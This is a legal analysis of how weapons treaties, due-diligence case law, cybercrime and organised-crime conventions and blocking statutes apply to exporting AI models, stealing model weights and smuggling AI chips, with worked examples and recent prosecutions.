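An AI model is hard to classify as a banned item. According to a UNODA toolkit (2026), a biological weapon generally consists of an agent and a way to deliver it, and model weights are neither. Article I also bans equipment, but only equipment designed to use an agent for hostile purposes, such as a sprayer. Giving someone software that helps design an agent is better described as assistance, and the words "in any way" are broad enough to cover it.

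Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention knowledge or intent. On the strictest reading, a state that unknowingly helped a weapons programme would break the treaty. Few states would accept that, because Article X obliges them to allow the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information for peaceful purposes. In 2006 the parties called for export controls that allow a relevant transfer only when its "intended use" is lawful. This suggests that a supplying state breaches Article III only if it knows the recipient's purpose or has good reason to suspect it, though the treaty does not specify the exact standard.

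The Chemical Weapons Convention has wider wording. Article I (reproduced in *CWC Treaty* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) bars parties from transferring chemical weapons to anyone, directly or indirectly, and from assisting "anyone", in any way, to do what the treaty forbids. *Information About the Convention*, published by India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), interprets this as covering help for individuals and groups as well as other states. A model is neither a chemical nor a biological weapon, so here too its transfer would be prohibited only if it counted as assistance. Article I also leaves open what the helper must know.

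The two treaties differ more in what they require of a government when companies, rather than officials, give the help. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges each party to forbid private persons on its territory to do anything that the treaty forbids a state to do, and to extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad. A government must therefore make it a crime for a software company to assist a chemical weapons programme anywhere. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention obliges each party to prevent the development, production and acquisition of biological weapons on its territory. It does not list assistance to someone abroad, so the duty to control a private supplier rests on Article III and the parties' later declarations.

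The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is narrower. Article I, quoted in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, binds only the five recognised nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or "in any way" assist a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. The United States can therefore give Britain a model for designing warheads without breaching Article I, but it cannot give one to Brazil. Article I would not apply if Malaysia supplied the model to Brazil. Article III binds every party that supplies nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, but an ordinary AI chip is not such equipment.

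The UN Security Council filled some of these gaps in 2004. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) explains that the Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes it binding on every UN member. It therefore binds even states that never joined the weapons treaties. *Resolution 1540 (2004)* bars states from supporting any non-state actor that tries to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires them to adopt and enforce laws against such attempts, and those laws must cover accomplices. A non-state actor is a person or body acting without the lawful authority of any state, so the term excludes a government's own weapons programme.

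The resolution also obliges states to control "related materials", including their export and reexport, whoever the recipient is. The UN Security Council defines these as materials, equipment and technology that "could be used" to design, make or use the weapons. The definition doesn't require anyone to intend such a use, but it covers only items that relevant treaties and arrangements cover or that appear on "national control lists".

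The resolution does not specify whose control list counts. While model weights were on the American list, one could have argued that every state had to control them if they could help with weapons design. Other governments would hardly have accepted this, since it would let one country create duties for all the others by editing its own regulations. It makes more sense to apply each state's own list, but then a state that lists little has little to control, and the resolution only calls on states to draw up lists where necessary. If the ministries adopt China's draft technology catalogue, some models could become "related materials" for China without affecting what Malaysia has to do.

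### Ordinary arms and military AI

A model that helps an army choose its targets is unrelated to biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that worry about those weapons has drawn attention away from intelligence, surveillance and targeting, for which companies and armed forces were already adapting commercial models.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, regulates transfers of conventional arms. More than 110 states have joined it, including China in 2020. The United States has signed it but not ratified it, and Russia has done neither. The treaty covers eight categories of weapons, from battle tanks and combat aircraft to small arms, along with their ammunition and certain parts. Transfers include exports, imports, transit and brokering. A party may not authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the items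 would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. It must assess other exports beforehand and refuse any that carry an overriding risk of consequences such as serious breaches of humanitarian law.

The treaty covers a model installed in a guided missile because the model is exported as part of the missile. A model that an army buys separately to analyse drone footage is not in any of the eight categories. The treaty covers parts only when the supplier exports them in a form that makes it possible to assemble one of the listed weapons. It is difficult to argue that a general-purpose model or a data-centre chip meets this condition.

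States have not agreed on a separate treaty for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. At a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rule book. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for the weaker outcome.

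### A pathogen model, a general-purpose model and a shipment of chips

The table shows what the treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and Resolution 1540 require in three situations.

| What the recipient gets | If a government supplies it | If a private company supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| A model built to design a pathogen, for a known weapons programme | Breach of the Biological Weapons Convention | The company's government must act against the supply |
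| A general-purpose model, for ordinary customers | No breach | No duty to stop the sale |
| AI chips, for a buyer with no known link to weapons | No breach | No duty to require a licence |

A government that gives the pathogen model to a foreign weapons programme is assisting that programme. The government knows what the model is for and who will use it, so the uncertainty about knowledge in Article III does not matter. If the recipient is a terrorist group, the government also breaches Resolution 1540.

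If a private company supplies a terrorist group, Resolution 1540 requires the company's government to have laws that punish it. The rules are less complete if the company supplies a foreign government's programme, because that programme is not a non-state actor and Article IV does not mention helping someone abroad. A government that knew of the supply and let it continue would still struggle to deny that it had assisted the programme, or to claim that it had the export controls the parties called for in 2006.

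A developer in Lyon that sells a general-purpose model to thousands of customers does not intend it for weapons, and almost none of the customers do either. The model may still be able to give real help with weapons, a risk that several developers could not rule out when they tested new models in 2025. But under the 2006 declaration, governments look at the intended use of the exports they allow, and here that use is peaceful. The parties also agreed not to use Article III to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes. In the preamble to Resolution 1540, the UN Security Council likewise said that efforts against proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation, though it added that states should not use peaceful aims as a cover for proliferation.

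France would have a duty to act if it learned that one customer was working for a biological weapons programme, and it could order the developer to close the account. If the developer had published the weights, neither France nor the developer could take the customer's copy away. A government that wanted a stricter rule might argue that states must prevent such a release when tests show that a model substantially helps with weapons. The wording "in any way" gives that argument some support, but the parties have not adopted it. They still disagree on older questions about transfers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that at an August 2026 meeting to prepare for a review conference in 2027, some parties wanted easier access to biological materials and technology, while others defended their right to restrict it.

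Chips are further removed from any weapon, because the buyer must still train or install a model, use it to work on a weapon and then make the weapon in a laboratory. The hardware does not show whether the buyer intends to do this or something harmless. These treaties do not require the supplying government to refuse a transfer if it has no information connecting the buyer to weapons. An exporting state may still put chips on its own control list, but it does so for its own security, not because a weapons treaty requires it.

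The treaties thus impose the clearest duty when the supplier knows the purpose of the transfer. The duty becomes less clear as the purpose becomes more general and as making the weapon depends more on other people's choices. Even so, a shipment of the same chips can become unlawful under the treaties if the supplying government learns that the buyer is a weapons laboratory.

### The duty not to let one's territory harm other states

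States also have a general duty, whether or not weapons are involved, not to knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts "contrary to the rights of other States". The International Court of Justice described this duty in its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment. In October 1946, two British destroyers had struck mines in the channel, in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors had died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the Court held Albania responsible because Albania watched the channel closely, must have known of the minefield and had not warned the ships.

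The Court accepted that a state does not necessarily know about everything that happens on its territory. But that state often holds the evidence, so the Court allowed the injured state to rely on inferences. It also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without permission. Under the same rule, a state that suffers an attack from a foreign data centre generally cannot send its own officers there, even if the host state fails in its duty.

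The Court explained the duty further in *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over factories on their border river. It held that a state must have suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance and supervise both public and private operators. When an industrial activity may seriously harm a neighbour, especially through a shared resource, the state must also assess the environmental impact beforehand. Uruguay had broken its duty to inform Argentina in time, but the Court did not find that it had failed to control the pollution. Under this standard, known as due diligence, a state that has acted reasonably does not break its duty merely because harm occurs.

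In July 2025 the Court applied the duty to greenhouse gases in an advisory opinion on climate change. Such opinions do not bind states, though governments and courts give them considerable weight. The Court held that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies. It accepted that many states contribute to the same harm. How much a state must do depends partly on its resources, the available science and international standards. The opinion supports the argument that a government should regulate risky private conduct before any victim can be identified. But the Court could draw on decades of environmental treaties and detailed scientific reports, and AI has nothing comparable.

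Four elements emerge from these cases:

- The state knows of the danger, or should have known.
- Serious harm to another state is foreseeable.
- The state has the capacity to influence the activity.
- It fails to take the measures that one could reasonably expect of it.

Suppose India gives Malaysia the name of a customer who is using rented chips in Johor to attack Indian hospitals. Malaysia now knows of serious harm, and its authorities can probably get the provider to close the account. If they do nothing, India has a strong case against Malaysia. The case is much weaker if no one has warned Malaysia, because its government does not know who imports AI chips. India could reply that a state should not benefit from never having asked, and *Pulp Mills* does require vigilance. But that judgment concerned a factory whose waste went into a shared river. Most data centres do nothing comparable,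 so it is doubtful that Malaysia must investigate every customer in advance.

The duty is even harder to apply to the country that a model came from. If the developer in Lyon publishes its weights and someone uses a copy in Brazil to defraud people in Canada, France has no control over the copy or the fraudster. Any duty France has would concern its decision to allow publication, when the harm was only one possibility among many. Even the developer's liability is uncertain. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives false information, it is relatively clear that the local company may be liable, but the foreign developer's responsibility is unsettled. A claimant would have to go a step further to hold the United States responsible for failing to regulate that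 developer.

### Harm without physical consequences

In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission adopted articles on preventing harm across borders. They would require a state to make dangerous activities subject to its prior approval, assess the risks, and notify and consult the states likely to suffer harm. Governments have not turned the articles into a treaty, but courts and scholars often refer to them. The articles cover activities with a low probability of causing disaster, as well as those with a high probability of causing lesser but significant harm, so they seem to suit the worst risks of AI.

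However, the articles apply only to activities that may cause harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission had in mind events such as a reactor leak or a dam burst. According to its commentary, the articles cover the risk that explosives in a weapons store will blow up by accident, but not the risk that someone will take the weapons out and use them in a war, because that use does not follow from storing them.

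Model weights stored on a server in Malaysia cannot physically harm people in Indonesia by accident, as an explosion could. If a recipient uses the model to help make a pathogen, people may suffer physical harm, but only because the recipient decided to make and release it. A data centre's effect on a river shared with a neighbouring country fits the articles, but it is unrelated to what the centre's customers train. A model that can act on its own, for instance by attacking a power station, is arguably closer to a dangerous machine. That argument would bring some AI systems nearer to the articles' scope, but not the sale of an ordinary model that acts only on instructions.

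Governments disagree about whether the general duty from the Corfu Channel case binds them in cyberspace, though it may seem better suited to networks because it is not limited to physical harm. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed, as a voluntary norm, that states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by digital means. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, among others, regard due diligence in cyberspace as a legal duty. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the practice and legal belief needed for such a rule. Britain and Israel have expressed similar doubts.

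The governments that accept the duty can reasonably argue that if a state must act when it knows that mines in its waters threaten foreign ships, there is no obvious reason to excuse it when it knows that servers on its land threaten foreign hospitals. Doubters can reply that states would probably not have called the norm voluntary if they thought the law already required it. They can also object that a state may know little about what passes through its networks, but this objection is weaker because the duty requires only reasonable measures. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an unofficial study of international law and cyber operations, reports that most of its experts accepted the duty but rejected a general obligation to monitor networks or to prevent attacks that nobody had yet begun to prepare.

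Even where the duty applies, it covers only acts that violate another state's rights, and theft of model weights may not qualify. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes three views of when one state's intrusion into computers in another violates sovereignty. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a state is enough. Most Western states require physical damage, a loss of function or interference with government functions. Britain does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule in this area, and the United States has avoided a clear position. A spy who copies weights leaves the original in place and working, so under the view of most Western states the spy's government has not violated the sovereignty of the owner's country. A third country whose servers carried the stolen file may therefore have had no duty to stop it. Whether states must make such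 hacking a crime depends separately on cybercrime treaties.

Kurosaki thinks that the law is moving towards the position of France and the African Union, partly because governments now treat model weights as security assets and want legal protection for them. This would make due diligence more useful against theft. But he relies largely on what states say about sovereignty, and customary law also requires consistent state practice. The United States and Britain might change their position to protect their own laboratories, though their intelligence services would then have to accept the same limits.

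### Helping another state to break the law

A state can also be responsible for what another state does with its help. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are separate from those on prevention, a state may not help another commit an internationally wrongful act if the assisting state knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful for it to commit. The International Court of Justice has accepted Article 16 as customary law.

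If a government supplies an AI system that it knows a foreign army is using to select civilians for attack, Article 16 covers the transfer even if the system isn't a weapon under the Arms Trade Treaty. The attacks are war crimes, the system contributes to them, and the supplying state would also break the law if it carried them out. Article 16 wouldn't cover supplying an ordinary office chatbot to the same army's payroll department, because the link to the crimes would be far too weak.

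Lawyers disagree about whether knowledge is enough to make a helping state responsible. The text of Article 16 requires only knowledge, but the Commission's commentary adds that the state must intend to facilitate the wrongful act. A government that knows what its customer will do but only wants the money could escape responsibility if courts require this intent, but not if they follow the text. Even under the text, a general awareness that a foreign army might misuse a model would not be enough, because the Commission did not expect states to bear the risk of every misuse of their aid.

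Article 16 also covers only help from one state to another, so it does not apply to a company that sells a model to a criminal gang. When a private company supplies a foreign government, a claimant must first show that the company's own government gave the help. A government that pays for the system or orders the company to deliver it has probably done so. Whether an export licence counts as help is more debatable, because the government has approved the specific transfer but has not supplied anything itself. If no licence was necessary, there is usually no government act on which to base a claim, so a government with fewer export controls may be harder to hold responsible for complicity.

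### The Council of Europe's AI convention

In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. Countries outside the Council may also join. The convention is meant to be legally binding, unlike the declarations from AI safety summits. It covers activities at any stage of an AI system's life that may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

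The parties must apply these rules to public authorities and to private actors working for those authorities. For other private companies, a government may apply the convention's main obligations or take different measures that serve the convention's purpose. Each government must also have procedures to identify and reduce risks, and must consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses of AI. If a French agency bought a foreign model to decide who gets welfare benefits, France would have to consider how the model might affect claimants' rights. But the convention does not require France to license exports of models, and it does not list countries or customers that developers may not supply.

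The convention also leaves out much of what worries governments about transfers. A state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still respect other international law, including human rights. It does not cover national defence at all. It also generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could affect people's rights. A government could therefore give a targeting model to an ally's army without breaching the convention, although the Arms Trade Treaty or Article 16 might still apply.

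The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. The United States, Britain and the European Union all signed in September 2024, but signing alone does not oblige them to carry it out. The convention was not in force at the end of 2025, and it binds nobody unless it has since received the required ratifications.

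Schwab and colleagues point out that five of the eleven non-member states that negotiated the convention were Latin American, and none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Malaysia and Singapore therefore had no part in writing it. They can join only after it enters into force and only if the Council of Europe invites them.

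## Do treaties on cybercrime and organised crime reach stolen models and smuggled chips?

Cybercrime treaties cover a hacker who breaks into a developer's servers and copies model weights. They fit much less well when an employee copies weights he is allowed to open, and they do not make chip smuggling a crime. Against smugglers, governments use their own export laws and an older UN treaty on organised crime, which works best when both governments treat the same conduct as criminal.

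### The Budapest Convention and the outside thief

The Council of Europe's 2001 *Convention on Cybercrime*, usually called the Budapest Convention, had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The United States is a party. China, India and Russia have not joined and are unlikely to, as Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025) write in *From Budapest to Hanoi*.

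The convention does not punish anyone directly. Each party must create certain offences in its own law, and its courts then apply that law.

Suppose a hacker in Brazil breaks into an American developer's server in Virginia and downloads the weights of an unpublished model. Both countries are parties to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Article 2 requires them to punish intentional access to a computer system "without right", which covers the break-in. If he instead intercepts the file as it travels between two of the developer's data centres, Article 3 on illegal interception applies. The convention defines "computer data" broadly enough to include weights whether they are software or technology, a question lawyers must settle under American export law.

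Parties may narrow Article 2 by requiring, for example, that the intruder got past a security measure. Under such a law, a person who finds weights on an unprotected server commits no offence. The offences also require intent, so they do not easily cover an intrusion that no person intended.

The convention covers the break-in but not possession of the stolen file. A company that asked the hacker to steal the weights can be liable for aiding him, but one that buys a copy a month later has not aided the break-in, because it was already over. A state that wants to punish the buyer needs another law, such as one on trade secrets or stolen property.

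### The employee

An engineer who works on a model usually has permission to open its weights. If he copies them onto his own drive and leaves for a competitor, it is doubtful that he accessed anything "without right". A prosecutor can argue that the permission covered only his work, but the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about the main American hacking statute in *Van Buren* (2021), where a police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was entitled to use. Courts elsewhere may decide differently, since the convention leaves the details to national law.

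The other offences fit model theft poorly. Copying a file is not data interference under Article 4, because it does not damage or alter the file. Computer-related fraud under Article 8 requires a loss of property, and a developer whose weights are copied still has them. Article 10 covers wilful copyright infringement on a commercial scale, but it is unclear whether copyright protects weights. These articles are even harder to apply to a customer who copies a model's behaviour from its answers, because he uses access he has paid for.

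The employee does commit illegal access if he uses a colleague's account to open files closed to him. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention also covers an employee who sells his password to a hacker, if he intends the buyer to use it for a break-in. But the most common form of insider theft, copying files the employee is allowed to see, falls mainly under trade secret law, and the Convention does not require states to criminalise it.

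### A model made for hacking

Article 6 also forbids selling or distributing "a device, including a computer program", that was designed or adapted primarily for offences such as illegal access, if the seller intends a buyer to use it for such an offence.

A criminal who further trains an open model on methods of breaking into banks and sells it to thieves meets both conditions. Even if the weights alone are only numbers, the seller would normally supply them with the software that runs them, and together they function like any other program.

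A developer that publishes a general-purpose model meets neither condition, even if the model turns out to be very good at finding security flaws. The developer did not design it primarily for crime and does not intend a break-in, although it may well expect some downloader to attempt one. Article 6 also does not cover a company that sells a model for testing its customers' own defences, because it expressly excludes authorised testing.

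A party may also reserve the right not to apply Article 6, except to the sale or distribution of passwords and similar access data. A party that does so could leave the sale of hacking models legal without breaching the convention.

### Which state may try the thief?

Under Article 22, every party must have jurisdiction over offences committed in its territory. A hacking offence can take place in more than one country, so Brazil can try the hacker because he acted there, and the United States can try him because the server was there. Unless it opts out, a party must also have jurisdiction over offences its nationals commit abroad, if the conduct is a crime where it happened or if it happened outside every state's territory.

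If the developer had kept the weights in Japan, Article 22 would not require the United States to claim jurisdiction merely because the victim was American, but the United States could still do so if its national law allowed it. When several parties claim the same case, they must consult each other, where appropriate, about who should prosecute, but the convention does not rank their claims.

A party that refuses to extradite a suspect solely because he is its national must submit the case to its own prosecutors if the other state asks. The prosecutors decide as they would in any comparable case, so a trial is not guaranteed.

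### The UN convention

Russia proposed a worldwide cybercrime treaty in 2017 as an alternative to the Budapest Convention. Western governments opposed it but joined the negotiations after losing a General Assembly vote 79 to 60 in 2019. The Assembly adopted the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024.

The resulting convention is closer to Budapest than Russia had wanted. Its articles on illegal access, interception and misuse of devices largely follow the older treaty, so an employee who copies weights is just as hard to reach. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo list eleven offences, including several new ones, such as grooming children online and spreading intimate images without consent. Two differences from Budapest could matter for stolen models. The new convention covers the laundering of criminal proceeds, which might reach a company that knowingly buys stolen weights.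 Propp and Kennedy-Mayo also read its fraud article as broader than Budapest's, because it mentions deception that makes a person do something they would not otherwise do. On that reading, it might cover a message that impersonates a manager and persuades an engineer to upload a checkpoint.

The jurisdiction article, also numbered 22, likewise requires each state to establish jurisdiction over offences committed in its territory. It expressly allows a state to claim jurisdiction over offences against its nationals or against the state itself, whereas the Budapest Convention merely doesn't rule this out. That would give the United States a stronger basis for jurisdiction in the Japanese example, if it joined and if courts treated a company as a national.

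#### Safeguards and objections

The convention requires parties to carry out their duties in line with international human rights law, and bars any interpretation that would permit suppressing free expression. A state may refuse legal assistance if it has substantial grounds to think that the request was made to punish someone for their race, religion or political opinions. Iran, with Russian support, forced seven votes against such safeguards in the last session, but only about twenty states sided with it each time.

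Critics reply that the safeguards depend on the state that applies them. The article on investigative powers mentions judicial review and proportionality, but leaves much to each party's domestic law. Two American defence lawyers cited by Propp and Kennedy-Mayo warn that governments could use the loose wording on intent against journalists and dissidents. Security researchers wanted an exemption, but the treaty only refers approvingly to their "legitimate activities" in an article on prevention. Someone who probes an AI developer's servers without permission, in order to report a weakness, would still have to rely on a sympathetic prosecutor or court.

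Some of these criticisms also apply to the Budapest Convention. One company feared that a state could force a visiting engineer to explain how the company's systems work. Budapest's Article 19 gives states almost the same power, but only for searches of computers in their own territory. Read that way, a government could make the engineer help search a local server but not one in California. The stronger objection is that any UN member may join the new convention, whereas Budapest applicants from outside the Council of Europe must have their laws reviewed and then be approved unanimously by the existing parties.

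#### Is it in force?

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is not yet in force. It needs 40 ratifications, and on 4 December 2026 it had 96 signatories but only three ratifications, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, which ratified between February and April 2026. The convention remains open for signature until 31 December 2026, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. The United States has not signed. After the signing ceremony in October 2025, the State Department told The Record that it "continues to review the treaty".

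| | Budapest Convention | UN cybercrime convention | UN organised crime convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Yes | No | Yes |
| United States | Party | Not signed | Party |
| China | Not a party | Signed | Party |
| Malaysia | Invited to join | Signed | Party |
| Singapore | Not a party | Not signed by late September 2026 | Party |

Governments are already discussing a protocol that would add offences to the UN Cybercrime Convention. China has proposed making it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI, and holding firms that provide technical support liable if they knew or should have known that a client was using it for crime, according to Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*. A company that rents out chips might count as such a firm. Russia wants to add the criminal use of AI, extremism and many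 other offences.

The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint. Anjum and Abdalla agree, because the convention is neutral about technology and fraud is a crime with or without AI. They want governments to show first what existing law fails to cover. Neither proposal would make it an offence simply to send a powerful model abroad.

### When chip smuggling is organised crime

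The UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, in force since 2003, has 192 parties. It applies to any "serious crime" that crosses a border and involves an organised criminal group. A serious crime is an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Chip smuggling can qualify, although the convention doesn't list it, or most other crimes, by name.

A group needs at least three people who act together over a period of time for financial or other material gain. Its crime is transnational if, for example, the group commits it in two states, or plans it in one and carries it out in another. Three traders who regularly ship H100s from Texas to China under false labels easily qualify, because deliberate breaches of American export law carry up to 20 years in prison. The treaty definition doesn't cover a trader acting alone or a spy who works for a government without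 seeking material benefit.

The four-year threshold lets states cooperate against crimes that nobody foresaw in 2000, when they adopted the treaty. But each state's own sentencing law determines which crimes count as serious.

#### Dual criminality

Most states extradite a person only if the conduct would also be a crime under their own law, a rule called dual criminality. The organised crime convention requires dual criminality for extradition and allows a state to refuse other assistance when it is absent.

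Suppose three Malaysian traders buy American chips and resell them to an online shop in China without the licence that BIS requires. They tell no lies and have no reason to suspect any link to weapons. This is a serious crime in the United States but may not be one in Malaysia, because the chip directive there, read literally, applies only if the trader knows of or suspects a link to weapons of mass destruction. Malaysia could therefore refuse to extradite the traders.

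If the traders know that the buyer is a missile laboratory, Malaysian law can punish them as well. The request then satisfies dual criminality, even though the two countries define the offence differently. Dual criminality usually depends on the conduct rather than the name of the crime, a rule that the Budapest Convention states explicitly for legal assistance.

Prosecutors can also bring charges over false statements, since smugglers often give suppliers or customs officers a false destination and nearly every country punishes some form of fraud or false declaration. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, as she changed planes in Vancouver. The United States accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that the alleged conduct was not a crime in Canada because Canada had no comparable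 sanctions. In May 2020 a judge in British Columbia disagreed, because the essence of the accusation was fraud. Canada never extradited Meng, who went home in September 2021 after a settlement with the American prosecutors.

Her case shows why governments wait for a suspect to travel. The United States has no extradition treaty with China and could not send officers there without China's consent, but it could ask Canada to act once she landed. Suspects can avoid this risk by staying at home or by travelling only through countries that would not extradite them.

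### Getting the evidence

Prosecutors also need records from abroad, which a cloud provider may delete within days. Under the Budapest Convention, American investigators who trace stolen weights to a Japanese server can ask Japan to preserve the data immediately. Japan must then keep it for at least 60 days so that they can submit a formal request to obtain it. If the evidence concerns a Budapest offence, Japan may not require dual criminality, meaning that the act is a crime in both countries, before preserving it. Japan may still refuse if the request concerns a political offence or would harm its essential interests. Every party to the convention must have a contact point available 24 hours a day.

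Preservation keeps evidence but does not stop the thief from copying the weights elsewhere. The convention also requires parties to give their authorities power to remove or block access to data on a computer they search. Japan could use that power on the server in Japan, but not on a second copy in a country outside the convention.

Investigators can sometimes obtain data without asking another government for help. Article 32 lets them open public data wherever it is stored, and reach private data in another party's territory with the consent of someone who may lawfully disclose it. A thief is unlikely to consent, so Article 18 may be more useful. It lets a state order a person in its territory to hand over data under that person's control, and does not say that the data must be stored there. An American court can therefore order an American cloud company to produce a customer's records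 from a server abroad, as a US statute of 2018 expressly allows. The other country may object, particularly if its privacy law forbids the disclosure.

A further protocol to the Budapest Convention would make it quicker to identify the customer behind an account, but the protocol needs five parties to take effect. In June 2026, the Council of Europe counted four parties and 48 signatories, including the United States.

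The UN convention would extend assistance with electronic evidence to any crime punishable by at least four years in prison, so it could cover messages between chip smugglers. Supporters expect this to help poorer countries in particular, since many lack bilateral treaties on legal assistance. But the rule applies to every party's laws, so China could ask Malaysia for emails about a breach of Chinese export controls if the breach carried a long enough sentence. American critics also worry that the convention gives the United States less room to refuse requests than some of its existing treaties do, including the one with China.

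### Three prosecutions

In each of these cases the authorities found the defendants on their own territory, so no court had to wait for an extradition.

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, was a software engineer at Google in California. Prosecutors said that from May 2022 he copied confidential files about the chips and software Google uses to train AI models, and uploaded them to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

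The court had territorial jurisdiction because Ding took the files in California. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 would also have applied if he had finished the theft in Beijing, because it covers conduct abroad when any act furthering the offence takes place in the United States. The files did not contain a model's weights, but the same statute could protect weights that a developer keeps secret. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he had hacked anything, which makes trade secret law much better suited than the Budapest offences to prosecuting insiders.

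In the second case, which began in Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the US Justice Department, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false paperwork to hide what the goods were and where they were going. Some of the chips were bound for China.

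American export law applied because a Texan company sent the goods from the United States. The prosecution therefore did not raise the harder question of whether American law applies when two foreigners trade a chip abroad. BIS's later willingness to license some advanced chips for China does not excuse an earlier export without a licence.

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men, two Singaporeans and a Chinese national, alleging that they lied to suppliers about who would ultimately use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, and the government said at the time that it did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. The case had not come to trial by late 2025.

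The charges are for fraud under Singapore's Penal Code, and the court has jurisdiction because the alleged deception took place in Singapore. Prosecutors must prove that the defendants deceived the suppliers, but not that anyone broke American export rules or that the chips reached China. The same law therefore could not be used against a trader who told his supplier the truth about the buyer.

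## What happens when one state's controls conflict with another state's law or with trade rules?

In 1982 the United States ordered several European manufacturers not to deliver equipment to the Soviet Union, and their own governments ordered them to deliver it. Data centres that rent AI chips to Chinese companies could soon face a similar choice between American and Chinese law.

### The pipeline dispute

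After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to it. The equipment was for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and to equipment that foreign companies made with American technology.

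The European Community protested that the extension broke international law. Britain forbade four companies to comply with it, and France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. When the subsidiary obeyed France, the US government cut it off from American supplies. Reagan lifted the ban in November 1982 after talks with his allies, so no international court ruled on it.

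A Dutch court ordered one company to fulfil a contract despite the American embargo. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to sell a French company 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. It then refused to deliver because of the embargo, according to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V.* In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*, the court found that neither nationality, the protective principle nor the effects principle allowed the United States to regulate the sale. Sensor was a Dutch company under a 1956 treaty between the two countries, regardless of who owned it. The embargo served American foreign policy rather than the narrower security interests that the protective principle covers. The court also could not see how a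 non-American exporter's sale of non-American goods had a direct and unlawful effect in the United States.

The judgment helps a Malaysian data centre whose parent company is American, and it supports objections to American control of chips made in Taiwan. It is less useful to a trader who resells a chip shipped from the United States, because the court relied on the geophones' foreign origin. The United States can also argue that chips for training weapons models threaten its security more directly than geophones did. The judgment was also an urgent ruling by a trial court in one country. A Malaysian judge could follow it and hold an operator to its contract, but could not make BIS allow the operator more chips.

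### Blocking statutes

A blocking statute forbids companies to comply with specified foreign laws. The European Union adopted one, Regulation 2271/96, in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It bars companies in the Union from complying with the laws listed in its annex and lets them claim damages for losses those laws cause them. The European Commission may let a company comply if refusing would seriously harm the company's interests.

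Proving why a company ended a contract can be difficult. Telekom Deutschland cut off an Iranian bank's telephone and internet services in 2018, after the United States reimposed sanctions. In *Bank Melli Iran* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a company need not normally give reasons for ending a contract. But if the evidence suggests that it acted to comply with a listed law, it must prove that it had another reason. The Court also told national judges to consider whether restoring the contract would cost the company too much. This mattered to Telekom because its group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

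The annex does not list the EAR, so a German cloud provider can turn away a Chinese customer because of American chip rules without breaching the regulation.

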